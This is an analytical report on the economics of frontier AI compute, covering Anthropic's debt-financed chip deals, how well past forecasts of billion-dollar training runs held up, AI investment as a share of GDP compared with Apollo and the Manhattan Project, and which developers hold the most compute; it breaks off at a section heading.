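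Judging by the interest rates, lenders did not see Anthropic as a hopeless risk. Without Broadcom's support, the interest rate on the $24 billion part of the debt would have been at most 2.75 percentage points higher, adding up to $660 million a year. That is less than 2% of Anthropic's annual computing bill at the third quarter's pace. The support is probably worth less than this maximum, because the junior lenders also charge more for being repaid last.

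But investors accepted Anthropic's risk without a guarantee on only 13% of the chip loan. Nobody knows whether they would have lent the other $30 billion at a reasonable rate without one. Broadcom has since also agreed to absorb losses on a further $63 billion lease. Together with two investment firms, it wants to finance more than 20 gigawatts for several AI companies by 2028. At the price of the first deal, that could take up to $690 billion of loans, and Broadcom would have to guarantee about $600 billion of them to back the same share.

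The guarantees are also least reliable when lenders most need them, because if demand for AI fell sharply, Anthropic might stop paying just as Broadcom's chip sales collapsed. Google is a safer guarantor because most of its income comes from elsewhere. Epoch AI's conclusion is well supported for the next year or so, but its evidence covers $50 billion of borrowing, not $900 billion of commitments.

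Anthropic's larger problem is that its customers have committed to very little future spending. In the first nine months of 2026, it earned 79% of its revenue from customers who pay for what they use, many of whom can leave with little or no notice. Contracts for future sales came to about $10.8 billion in June. Anthropic said in the filing that it may take on obligations "based on revenue expectations that may not be realized".

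Growth may already have slowed more than the quarterly figures suggest. Anthropic's annualized revenue was reportedly $65 billion by the end of July and averaged $68 billion over the whole third quarter. Steady growth between those figures would be roughly 8% a month, or about 27% a quarter, barely above the 25% that the coming year's commitments require. This calculation is rough because the July figure comes from press reports and may be based on a different definition of revenue.

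Williams thinks Anthropic can easily pay for its commitments if the slowdown was temporary, but could struggle if demand for products like its coding agent is close to saturation. You and Bye think the boom of early 2026 may have come from coding agents crossing a threshold of usefulness, as ChatGPT once did. If so, growth would slow until models cross another. Even then, they expect revenue to keep rising for a while, because many potential customers have yet to adopt existing models.

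Slower growth wouldn't bankrupt Anthropic quickly, given its cash. The company would more likely cut the spending it still controls, and contracts already fix much of its computing. Because Anthropic needs inference to earn revenue, computing for experiments and training runs would be the easiest to cut.

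## Forecasts of billion-dollar to hundred-billion-dollar runs

Whether Anthropic's long contracts make sense depends on how much computing developers will want years from now. Forecasters have predicted training costs since at least 2018, with mixed results. Several expected the first billion-dollar model by 2026. No known final training run has cost that much, although OpenAI and Anthropic each now spend about $1 billion on computing every week or two.

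### The 2018 trend

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) plotted the largest training runs from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero and found that the computation they used had doubled every 3.4 months, growing more than 300,000-fold since 2012. Doubling every two years, the historical pace for chips, would have given sevenfold growth. The analysis did not forecast a cost or an end date, but OpenAI's Greg Brockman told a House committee that the company expected the trend to continue for five more years, using only proven hardware.

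In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, published two months after OpenAI's analysis, Carey (2018) worked out how long anyone could afford to continue the trend. Carey started from a rough guess that AlphaGo Zero cost $10 million, including the experiments before the final run. Renting the chips for the final run at Google's public price would have cost $35 million, but Carey assumed that Google's own cost was about a tenth of that.

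The computation used in the largest experiments was growing about tenfold a year, while the price of computation fell tenfold every 4 to 12 years. Carey concluded that the cost of the largest experiment would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. A small arithmetic error makes these intervals 7–9% too long. Carey assumed that a company would spend at most $20 billion on an experiment, roughly the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google, and that the US government would spend at most $200 billion.

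On these assumptions, companies could keep up for 3.5 to 4.5 years and the government for 5 to 6. Specialized chips that made computing a thousand times cheaper would add three or four years. Carey thought Brockman's prediction of five years was bold because companies would have to drop out before then.

Carey was right that the trend couldn't last, but it ended while developers were still spending a tiny fraction of what they could have afforded. If computation had kept doubling every 3.4 months, the largest training run would have used 570,000 times as much as AlphaGo Zero by March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. GPT-4 used about 60 times as much. Under Carey's projection, the largest experiment of mid-2020 would have cost between $270 million and $590 million, while the hardware for GPT-3's entire development cost an estimated $4 million.

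### Cotra's path and the superforecasters

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra of the foundation Open Philanthropy published a forecast of when AI would transform the economy. Her method, known as biological anchors, compared the computation needed to train such an AI with biological quantities, such as the computation a human brain performs. To estimate when a developer could afford the training, she also had to forecast how much anyone would spend on a single run.

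According to Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Cotra expected the most expensive run of 2025 to cost $1 billion in 2020 dollars. She then estimated what companies would pay for a whole project and how much of that would go to computing for the final run. From these estimates, she projected that the cost of the most expensive run would double every two years until 2040. Growth would then slow until a run cost 1% of the largest economy's output. On this path, the first $100 billion run would come in about 2038.

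Grok 4, the most expensive known run of 2025, cost an estimated $490 million, or about $400 million in 2020 dollars. That is closer to Cotra's conservative forecast of $300 million than to her main forecast of $1 billion. When she updated her forecast in 2022, she was less confident that there would be a $1 billion run by 2025. She also expected the most expensive run to be an unreleased one, and thought such runs might cost two to eight times as much as released ones. If a developer did such a run in 2025, her $1 billion forecast could still be right.

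Forecasts from a 2022 tournament were much lower. About 30 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, forecast the computing cost of the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024. Their median was $35 million. Many had estimated the cost at the time and multiplied it by a modest factor.

The superforecasters could change their answers until October 31, 2022. By then OpenAI had probably finished the main training of GPT-4, which cost $40 million even by the lower, amortized estimate. So an unannounced run had very likely already exceeded their forecast for 2024. The question covered unreleased models, but the forecasters did not mention in their written reasoning that the largest run might be secret.

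Their long-term forecast was even less accurate. Hadshar calculates from their medians for 2024 and 2050 that they expected the cost of the largest experiment to double every 8.4 years. At that rate it would reach about $300 million in 2050. Training Grok 4 cost more than that in 2025.

Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, is more favorable to Cotra, calling her "pretty close" on the growth in spending. But it measures spending on chips and data centers, while she forecast the cost of a single run. Her forecast of $1 billion in 2025 implied growth of about 3.5× a year from GPT-3's roughly $2 million, somewhat faster than actual growth. After 2025 she forecast growth of only 1.4× a year, far slower than the growth in either the cost of record runs up to Grok 4 or the companies' computing budgets.

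### The line that crossed American national output

In January 2022, Lohn and Musser of CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, published *AI and Compute*, which extended OpenAI's trend to show that it could not continue. They priced the computation at Google's cloud rates and, to avoid overstating the cost, assumed that the chips always ran at full speed. On that basis GPT-3 cost $1.65 million, though they thought $4.6 million was more realistic.

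The trend implied that a final training run would cost more than $450 million by the end of 2021, $3.5 billion by October 2022 and about $450 billion by October 2024. In June 2026, the cost of one run would exceed the annual GDP of the United States. Cheaper chips would delay that point only slightly, to November 2026 if computing per dollar doubled every four years, or to May 2027 if it doubled every two years.

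Because nobody was going to pay that much, Lohn and Musser predicted that the trend would break within two or three years, if it hadn't already. It had already broken, since a model on the trend line at GPT-3's release would have used more than five times GPT-3's computation. Minerva, the most expensive system in Cottier's first study, cost an estimated $3.27 million in June 2022, less than a hundredth of the trend's projected cost for six months earlier.

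Lohn and Musser were less accurate about what would follow. They expected progress to come more from new algorithms and specialized applications than from "brute-force" scaling. But growth in computation of a few hundred percent a year is still very fast, though slower than doubling every 3.4 months. Grok 4 used about 1,600 times as much computation as GPT-3, which came out five years earlier. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* later noted that growth had slowed at the start of the 2020s and that demand for the largest models seemed to be slowing too. Demand recovered after ChatGPT's success.

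### The forecasts of 2023 and 2024

The next forecasts came from people with better data or inside knowledge. In an investor presentation that TechCrunch obtained in spring 2023, Anthropic wrote that its next frontier model would require $1 billion of spending over 18 months. In an April 2024 interview, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, predicted that a single training run would cost close to $1 billion that year and up to $10 billion within two more years. In another interview that summer, he said that models costing $10 billion or $100 billion would arrive in 2025, 2026 or perhaps 2027.

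Cottier and colleagues made a more cautious forecast by applying their measured growth rate of 2.4× a year to GPT-4's amortized cost of $40 million in March 2023. At that rate, the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. They also interpreted Amodei's figure for 2024 as an amortized cost, and noted that it was ahead of the historical trend.

In the essay series *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner extrapolated the size of the largest training clusters, which he expected to grow about tenfold every two years. The largest cluster would cost tens of billions of dollars and draw about one gigawatt in 2026, rising to more than $1 trillion and about 100 gigawatts by 2030. These are purchase prices, so the first run on a trillion-dollar cluster might use up less than a tenth of that sum.

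### Sorting the forecasts by what they measure

A billion-dollar figure can refer to the cost of a final training run, the price of a cluster, or a company's annual computing bill. Developers reached these milestones at very different times.

| Amount | Final training run | Purchase price of one cluster | One company's computing in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | No known case; the record is $490 million | By 2024 | By 2024 |
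| $10 billion | No known case | Around the end of 2025 | 2025 |
| $100 billion | No known case | No known case | Not yet; OpenAI expected $50 billion for 2026 |

The cluster dates are rough estimates. GPT-4.5 probably trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s in 2024, which would cost $1 billion to $2.5 billion at $25,000 each. Microsoft's site in Atlanta had the capacity of very roughly 470,000 H100s in December 2025, judging by how many GPT-4-scale runs it could do. That many H100s would cost about $12 billion at the same price. The last column is more reliable because it is based on OpenAI's reported spending.

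Amodei's forecast of $1 billion in 2024 and $10 billion by 2026 is therefore wrong for final runs, about right for clusters, and too low for yearly spending. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs at close to $40 billion a year, based on the third quarter of 2026. Amodei was talking about a single training run, so the forecast was wrong under the plain meaning of his words. Counting it as correct if it fits any of the three definitions would make it too easy to get right.

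Anthropic's 2023 statement to investors is more credible because it specified a period and a purpose for the spending. The company's computing bill was already $433 million that year and growing about fourfold annually, so spending a total of $1 billion over the stated 18 months was realistic. Training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released near the end of that period, cost only tens of millions of dollars.

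Cottier and colleagues specified both the measure and the date for their $1 billion forecast. With a few weeks left, that figure is about twice the known record, so the forecast will probably be too high unless a developer announces a larger run. An error of a factor of two after almost four years is still good by this field's standards. They also estimated that cluster prices were growing 2.5× a year from the $800 million price of GPT-4's cluster, which implies $26 billion by the start of 2027.

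Aschenbrenner's figure for 2026 also looks about right. 东方财富网's *海外研选* (2026) reports that the brokerage Bernstein estimates a one-gigawatt AI data center costs $34.6 billion to $39.5 billion to build. Anthropic's financiers borrowed $34.5 billion to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's chips. But Aschenbrenner's figures for 2030, 100 gigawatts and $1 trillion, don't fit Bernstein's prices, at which 100 gigawatts would cost at least $3.5 trillion.

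### An extrapolation from GPT-4.5

Anyone can make a forecast like Cottier and colleagues' with one formula:

years until a target = ln(target ÷ starting cost) ÷ ln(yearly growth)

GPT-4.5 is a reasonable starting point. The midpoint of the estimates for its final run is about $390 million at cloud prices, and OpenAI probably finished the run around the end of September 2024. If costs grow 2.4× a year, the first $1 billion run would come ln(1,000 ÷ 390) ÷ ln(2.4) = 1.08 years later, in October 2025. The same calculation gives the other dates.

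| Yearly growth | $1 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | February 2026 | June 2029 | October 2032 |
| 2.4× | October 2025 | June 2028 | February 2031 |
| 3.5× | July 2025 | May 2027 | March 2029 |

All three forecast dates for a $1 billion run have passed, and no known run has cost that much. The choice of growth rate doesn't explain the miss, because it moves the $1 billion date by only seven months. It matters much more for distant targets, moving the $100 billion date by three and a half years.

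The dates also depend on the starting cost. If GPT-4.5 cost $200 million, the low end of its range, every date is six to twelve months later. At 2× growth, the first $1 billion run would then come in January 2027, so the trend could still be holding at that very slow rate. Cottier and colleagues' starting point, $40 million in March 2023, gives November 2026 at 2.4× growth. That is 13 months later than the table, mainly because they used amortized cost instead of cloud prices.

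A pause in growth delays every later date by the length of the pause. If the record cost stays at Grok 4's $490 million until the end of 2026 and then grows 2.4× a year again, the first $1 billion run comes in October 2027, the first $10 billion run in June 2030 and the first $100 billion run in January 2033. There is little evidence yet that developers will return to that growth rate.

### Why the forecasts missed

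The largest errors came from the choice of trend. Between 2012 and 2018, researchers moved from a pair of gaming cards to the data centers of the world's richest companies, a jump they could make only once. A later analysis with more data, mentioned by Hadshar, found a doubling time of about six months rather than 3.4 months. Even at that rate, a forecast starting from AlphaGo Zero would have been too high, at 1,800 times its computation by GPT-4's release, because AlphaGo Zero was unusually large for its day. The superforecasters made the opposite mistake and treated a rapidly growing cost as nearly constant.

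Errors about chip prices affected the forecasts less. In Lohn and Musser's calculation, assuming that prices halve every two years instead of staying constant shifted the forecast by only 11 months. None of these forecasts allowed for rising prices, although Lohn and Musser warned that demand might outrun supply. 张, in *生存还是毁灭*, reports that one-year rental prices for AI chips rose by about a third in the year to October 2026. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% utilization, an increase of a third from $2 per chip-hour raises the cost from $140 million to almost $190 million. Higher prices also give developers a reason to do smaller runs.

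The turn to reinforcement learning better explains why the predicted billion-dollar run has not appeared. Forecasters in 2024 assumed that each new frontier model would need a much larger pre-training run, but GPT-5 probably did not, because OpenAI had turned to post-training. Much of the money that might have funded a larger run went to experiments and, as user demand grew, to inference. Forecasters therefore overestimated the cost of a run and underestimated a company's total spending.

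Algorithms also improved faster than forecasters expected. Cotra assumed that better methods would make training about 30% more efficient each year. Astral Codex Ten cites a figure of 200%, based on Epoch AI's data, which means that efficiency tripled each year. Cotra had relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's study of image recognition. She assumed slower progress for general AI because researchers can't directly optimize a task that no system can yet do. But later research found faster progress on hard tasks than on easy ones such as matching AlexNet, where researchers have already made most of the simple improvements.

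Cotra said she had spent less time estimating how quickly training methods become more efficient than on any other part of her model, though this estimate had a large effect on her date for transformative AI. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a $100 million run after three years achieves what would have cost $2.7 billion at the start. A developer can therefore train a much better model without spending more per run, which fits Kaplan's statement that Anthropic stayed at the frontier in 2026 mostly with runs below 10²⁶ FLOP. The developer may still choose a larger run, as Amodei argued after DeepSeek's release.

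### Forecasts for 2030

In August 2024, Epoch AI researchers concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, with electricity and chips as the tightest limits. That is 400 times as much computation as Grok 4 used. The researchers didn't claim that a developer would choose to pay for such a run.

Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan project get* estimates the cost of a similar run. A government that invested $244 billion a year for three years, or $732 billion in total, could do a 100-day run of 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP about two years sooner than the existing trend would allow. At Cottier and colleagues' depreciation rate, hardware loses about 8% of its value in 100 days, so the run itself would use up roughly $60 billion of the investment.

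Delays in construction could slow growth well before money runs out. In Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, the wait for new computing grows with the size of the investment:

| Investment in computing | What the developer has to do | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | About six months |
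| $3 billion | Build a data center | 1–2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Build a very large data center or power plant | 2–3 years |

Suppose a developer finishes each run before ordering hardware for one ten times as large, and a run takes six months. If chips take six months to arrive, the developer can scale up tenfold every year, but if they take two and a half years, it can scale up tenfold only every three years, or about 2.15× a year. Real developers avoid some of this delay by ordering early, but then they have to commit billions of dollars before they know whether the previous model was worth its cost.

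Epoch AI forecasts the number of large models up to 2030 under conservative, median and aggressive scenarios. The scenarios differ in how much is invested in the largest run, how many models there are each year and how many of them are close to the largest run. Using a wide range of scenarios is sensible because forecasts based on a single growth rate have done badly.

Deutsche Bank published the highest recent forecast in October 2026, estimating that the hardware to train an artificial general intelligence, an AI that matches humans across most tasks, would cost $900 billion. This is the price of buying the hardware, not of a single training run. According to 新浪网's *德银：2030年或迎来超级智能时代 但AI投资回报并不依赖AGI实现* (2026), the bank assumed that the training would take 10³⁰ FLOP. Finishing in four months would require 7.8 million of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and 26 gigawatts of power. If current trends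 continue, the bank expects the hardware to cost about $200 billion by 2030, and a single run about $20 billion.

At 2026 prices, the run would cost just under $100 billion. The hardware would lose about 10% of its value, or $92 billion, in four months, and the electricity would cost around $6 billion at eight cents per kilowatt-hour. In Deutsche Bank's figures for 2030, a run also costs a tenth as much as the hardware.

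The hardware price is plausible but slightly low. It comes to $34.6 billion per gigawatt, the bottom of Bernstein's range. Vera Rubin systems are at the top, at $39.5 billion per gigawatt, which would bring the total to just over $1 trillion. That is more than the nearly $800 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together expect to invest in 2026.

The assumed speed is more optimistic, since each chip would have to sustain about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second for four months, 12 times the usual peak of an H100. Deutsche Bank probably assumed that nearly all the training would use very low-precision numbers. At Grok 4's cost per FLOP, the run alone would cost $980 billion, so the bank is counting on new chips to make training about ten times cheaper than it was in 2025. The further fall in the hardware price by 2030 would require computing per dollar to improve 1.4× to 1.6×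 a year, somewhat faster than Epoch AI's estimate of 1.35×.

But the weakest assumption is that the system would need 10³⁰ FLOP. Nobody knows how much computation it would need, and the amount falls as methods improve. If 10³⁰ FLOP would be enough with today's methods, and efficiency keeps improving threefold a year, about 1.2 × 10²⁸ would be enough four years later. At the bank's prices for 2030, that run would cost roughly $250 million, about half what Grok 4 cost to train.

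## AI spending compared with the Manhattan Project, Apollo and national output

The $900 billion of hardware that Deutsche Bank describes, which nobody has bought yet, would cost more than twice as much as the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program combined, in today's dollars. The most expensive known training run cost far less than either program. But the industry's investment in 2026 alone, spent or budgeted, exceeds the two programs' combined cost.

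### What the two government programs cost

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost $2.2 billion between 1942 and 1946. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* converts this to $22 billion in 2008 dollars. Prices have risen by a little over half since 2008, so the cost is about $34 billion in today's dollars.

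Apollo is harder to price. NASA's total for 1960 to 1973 was $19.4 billion, or about $150 billion today by the same method. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* gives $25.8 billion, or $309 billion in 2025 dollars. It seems to count more of the ground facilities, salaries and overhead, and it uses NASA's price index for aerospace projects, which has risen faster than ordinary prices. Adjusted for ordinary inflation instead, $25.8 billion is about $200 billion.

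Measuring each program as a share of national output avoids having to choose a price index. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Manhattan Project and Apollo both peaked at 0.4% of US gross domestic product (GDP). FRED's *Gross Domestic Product* (2026) supports the Apollo figure. GDP averaged $780 billion in fiscal year 1966, and the $3.0 billion Apollo received that year was 0.38% of it.

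The Manhattan Project's figure is less certain. The Congressional Research Service dates the peak to 1946 and also puts it at 1% of federal spending. The GDP and federal spending shares can both be right only if the government was spending about 40% of GDP, which it did in 1944 and 1945 but not in 1946, so the GDP share is plausible but the year is probably wrong.

US GDP was running at $33.0 trillion a year in the third quarter of 2026, according to JEC Republicans' *Q3 2026, Advance Estimate* (2026), so 0.4% of GDP would now be $132 billion a year. Apollo's spending peaked at roughly $42 billion in inflation-adjusted dollars, according to The Planetary Society's *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*. Because the economy has grown so much since then, $42 billion is only 0.13% of today's GDP. A comparison in inflation-adjusted dollars therefore makes Apollo look about a third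 as large as it was relative to the economy at the time.

American telecommunications companies invested roughly $120 billion of private money in 2000, at the height of the rush to lay fiber-optic cable. That was 1.2% of that year's GDP of $10.25 trillion, three times Apollo's peak share.

### One run, one developer and the whole industry

Grok 4's final training run cost an estimated $490 million in 2025, when GDP was $30.8 trillion:

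$0.49 billion ÷ $30,800 billion = 0.0016%

Apollo's peak share was about 250 times larger. Even a $100 billion run would fall short of 0.4% of today's GDP.

OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026:

$50 billion ÷ $33,000 billion = 0.15%

That is more than a third of Apollo's peak share, for one company. If OpenAI's spending triples again in 2027, it will pass 0.4%.

The industry's capital expenditure, the money it spends on long-lived assets such as chips and data centers, is much larger. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports an estimate by the research firm TrendForce of $957 billion in 2026 for nine American and Chinese companies, up 106% from 2025:

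$957 billion ÷ $33,000 billion = 2.9%

Other counts give similar results. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the planned 2026 spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $720–740 billion, or 2.2% of GDP. *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026) also includes Oracle and SpaceX, and reports that spending reached an annual rate of $1 trillion in the third quarter.

These totals overstate what the United States spends on AI. They include data centers in other countries. Chinese companies also account for a little over a tenth of TrendForce's total, judging by an earlier forecast in Evertiq's *AI server shipments forecast raised to 31% YoY in 2026* (2026). The totals also include investment that has little to do with AI. By Fitzgerald's figures, $27.6 billion of the $78.7 billion Amazon invested in the third quarter went to businesses other than its cloud division.

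Klein uses a narrower measure, US business investment in computers, telecoms equipment and data center buildings, which was 2.5% of GDP in the third quarter of 2026, compared with an average of 1.3% from 2009 to 2024. The increase of 1.2 percentage points, about $400 billion a year, is probably the fairest estimate of the boom's size within the United States. That increase is three times the share of GDP that either the Manhattan Project or Apollo reached at its peak.

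| Spending in one year | Amount | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, peak year | about $0.9 billion | 0.4% |
| Apollo, 1966 | $3.0 billion | 0.4% |
| Telecoms investment, 2000 | about $120 billion | 1.2% |
| Grok 4's final training run, 2025 (estimate) | $490 million | 0.0016% |
| OpenAI's computing, 2026 (company forecast) | $50 billion | 0.15% |
| US computer and data center investment above its earlier average, 2026 | about $400 billion | 1.2% |
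| Capital expenditure of nine companies, 2026 (estimate) | $957 billion | 2.9% |

EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026) describes a Brookings Institution paper in which the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh projects $10.3 trillion of US investment in AI infrastructure from 2025 to 2032. That would average 3.63% of GDP a year, a larger share than the railroad boom, the usual historical comparison for the largest private booms.

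This compares a projection for AI with a completed boom, but the projection doesn't require much more growth. TrendForce's figures imply that the nine companies invested about $465 billion in 2025, which brings the total for 2025 and 2026 to $1.4 trillion. The remaining $8.9 trillion would require about $1.5 trillion a year from 2027 to 2032. TrendForce expects the nine companies to exceed that in 2027, so their spending could then stay flat and still reach the total by 2032, although some of it is outside the United States.

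### Where the comparison breaks down

The government did not need the Manhattan Project or Apollo to earn money, because it was the customer for both. The original estimate for the Manhattan Project was about $148 million through 1944. The project cost 15 times as much, and congressional leaders gave it effectively unlimited funding.

AI companies must fund this spending from profits, lenders or shareholders. Fitzgerald calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had $62 billion of free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital expenditure) in the twelve months to September 2026, 70% less than a year earlier. *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026) cites a London research firm's forecast that data center spending will leave a $600 billion gap in the biggest cloud companies' finances.

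Private funding can also stop suddenly. After railroad financier Jay Cooke's bank failed in 1873, more than 100 railroads went bankrupt and a five-year depression followed, according to *By 1873, The Railroad Boom Had Built Some Of The Largest Fortunes* (Tiarsmith, 2026). A sudden stop today would be expensive because companies have signed contracts for future purchases. Google alone had $924 billion of these commitments at the end of September 2026.

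Apollo had one goal, and its funding peaked three years before the first landing because most of the development was done by then. AI investment has no such end point, and much of it goes to uses other than frontier models. The same chips also run advertising systems, recommend videos and serve cloud customers. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing power (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories within Google and Meta) probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

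Development compute is the closest equivalent to a government research program. OpenAI and Anthropic together spend about $90 billion a year on computing. If half goes to development, that is $45 billion, or 0.14% of GDP. All five developers together had a little more than twice the computing of these two, so their combined development compute might be 0.3% of GDP. This estimate is rough because nobody outside Google and Meta knows how those companies divide their chips between development and other uses. If it is about right, frontier AI research is still somewhat smaller, relative to the economy, than Apollo was at its peak.

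AI hardware also loses value quickly. Google spent about 65% of its technical investment in the third quarter on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years, and the rest on data centers, which last seven to 40 years. If the same split applies to all $957 billion, the companies will buy about $620 billion of servers and networking equipment in 2026. At the depreciation rate that Cottier and colleagues used, this equipment loses $174 billion of its value in the first year, or 0.5% of GDP, which is more than Apollo's peak share. A six-year-old chip is worth little, whereas railroad track and fiber-optic cable can stay useful for decades after their first owners go bankrupt.

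Spending equal to 2.9% of GDP adds less than 2.9% to GDP. Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) notes that much of the AI investment buys imported goods, which reduces its net contribution.

### How long the growth could last

Spending that grows faster than the economy takes up a rising share of it. The time until it reaches a given share is:

years = ln(target share ÷ current share) ÷ ln(growth of spending ÷ growth of GDP)

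US GDP grew 5.9% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, before adjusting for inflation, and its growth has averaged about 6% a year since 1947. The table uses an assumed growth rate of 6% a year. All the starting amounts are for late 2026, with Grok 4 still the record run.

| Spending | Starting amount | Growth per year | Years to 1% | Years to 5% | Years to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest final training run | $490 million | 2.4× | 8.0 | 9.9 | 10.8 |
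| OpenAI's computing | $50 billion | 3× | 1.8 | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| Nine companies' capital expenditure | $957 billion | 1.7× | Passed | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| The same, with slower growth | $957 billion | 1.2× | Passed | 4.4 | 10.0 |

The largest cloud companies' capital expenditure has recently grown 1.7× a year, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, AI investment would pass 5% of US GDP in early 2028 and 10% in mid-2029. American businesses and households invest a little under a fifth of GDP each year, so at 10%, AI would account for more than half of the usual total. Foreign money and sites ease this limit, since $1 trillion is only about 1% of world output.

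OpenAI's growth rate is even harder to sustain. If it continued, the company's computing bill would exceed the investment of all nine companies in about five years. Epoch AI expects the leading developers to eventually reach the limit of the world's chip supply, because their computing is growing faster than that supply. After that, they could keep quadrupling their computing each year only if the whole industry more than doubled its investment annually. Even if investment only doubled each year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $4 trillion in 2029, about 10% of US GDP.

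### What AI would have to earn

Suppose investors want a return of 10% a year, servers last six years and buildings last 20. If spending is split between servers and buildings as it is at Google, each dollar invested has to earn about 19 cents a year at first, after running costs. The $957 billion invested in 2026 would therefore have to earn around $180 billion a year.

Each later year of investment adds to that. If investment stays at a constant share of a growing economy, the industry eventually has to earn about 1.2 times as much each year as it invests. Running the data centers is cheap by comparison. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the cost of a typical one-gigawatt site at $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. But companies also have to pay for staff and sales. If, for illustration, 60 cents of each dollar of revenue are left to cover the investment, annual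 revenue has to be twice annual investment.

| Investment, as a share of GDP | Revenue needed, as a share of GDP | Revenue needed in today's economy |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | $660 billion a year |
| 5% | 10% | $3.3 trillion a year |
| 10% | 20% | $6.6 trillion a year |

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 ran at an annual rate of $68 billion, or 0.2% of GDP. Sustaining investment at the current 2.9% of GDP would take about $1.9 trillion of revenue a year, 28 times Anthropic's. Cloud services and advertising, which also pay for these data centers, already bring in part of that revenue, and some will come from abroad.

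The 1% level looks affordable if AI becomes a very large but ordinary industry. At the 5% level, customers would have to pay AI companies a sum equal to a fifth of all wages, since employees' pay is roughly half of US GDP. They would do that only if AI replaced much paid work or made the economy much larger. At 10%, the sum would equal two-fifths of all wages.

Epoch AI argues that continued scaling would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth. Faster growth would make a high level of investment easier to afford, but it would barely delay the limit on investment growth. If GDP grew 20% a year instead of 6%, investment growing 1.7× a year would reach 10% of GDP in 3.6 years instead of 2.6. Investment growth has to slow eventually unless the economy grows as fast as investment.

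Computing power would keep growing if investment slowed, because a constant budget buys about 35% more of it each year. The slowdown might not limit the largest training runs for a long time either, because Grok 4's run cost about 0.05% of what the nine companies will invest in 2026, and a $10 billion run would cost about 1%.

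## Moonshot, SpaceXAI and the question of who can still pay

The industry as a whole could pay for far larger training runs than any known, but only a few developers have the computing power to attempt them. Epoch AI tracks five: OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and the frontier laboratories within Google and Meta. The estimates below, in H100-equivalents, show the total computing power each developer used for research, training and inference in December 2025.

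| Developer | Median estimate | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Power capacity that OpenAI disclosed |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's total, and a guess at DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | An OpenAI memo, cloud bills, one large Amazon site |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's total, and a guess at the laboratory's share |
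| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Two data centers in Memphis |

The ranking of the companies with the most computing power is uncertain. Google owned about five million H100-equivalents, more than any other company, but Epoch AI notes that about half of its machine learning capacity goes to its cloud business. Advertising and recommendation systems use part of the rest. The figure for Anthropic relies partly on an estimate of 1.4 gigawatts in an internal OpenAI memo. OpenAI has told investors that it has more computing power than Anthropic, so it had a reason to guess low.

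More computing power doesn't guarantee a better model. Anthropic had about two-thirds of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025, yet a year later its Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score of any publicly available model, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Meta had roughly a million H100-equivalents and was still trying to catch up in May 2026. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, counts only four substantive providers of closed models.

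Few models came near the top long before training became this expensive. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted the notable models that used more than a tenth as much computation as the largest run, and found a historical median of three a year. The yearly count has grown by about 11% a year since 2010, although the trend is weak. Rising costs therefore haven't visibly reduced the number of models near the top, but one developer can release several of them, so the number of developers may have grown more slowly or not at all.

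### How universities fell behind

AlexNet came from the University of Toronto, and almost any computer science department could have bought its two graphics cards. Grok 4's final training run cost about 490,000 times as much as those cards.

A $1 million research grant now buys 500,000 H100-hours at $2 each, or about 7 × 10²³ FLOP at 40% utilization. That is more than twice the compute OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020, but only a seven-hundredth of what xAI used for Grok 4. Nonprofit laboratories with more money are also far behind. The Allen Institute for AI trained Olmo 3 on 1,024 H100s, while SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five developers, had the equivalent of 600 such clusters.

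Universities have also lost researchers to companies that can offer more computing power. Academics can still follow industry closely where models are small. According to Epoch AI, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release.

### SpaceXAI rents its clusters to rivals

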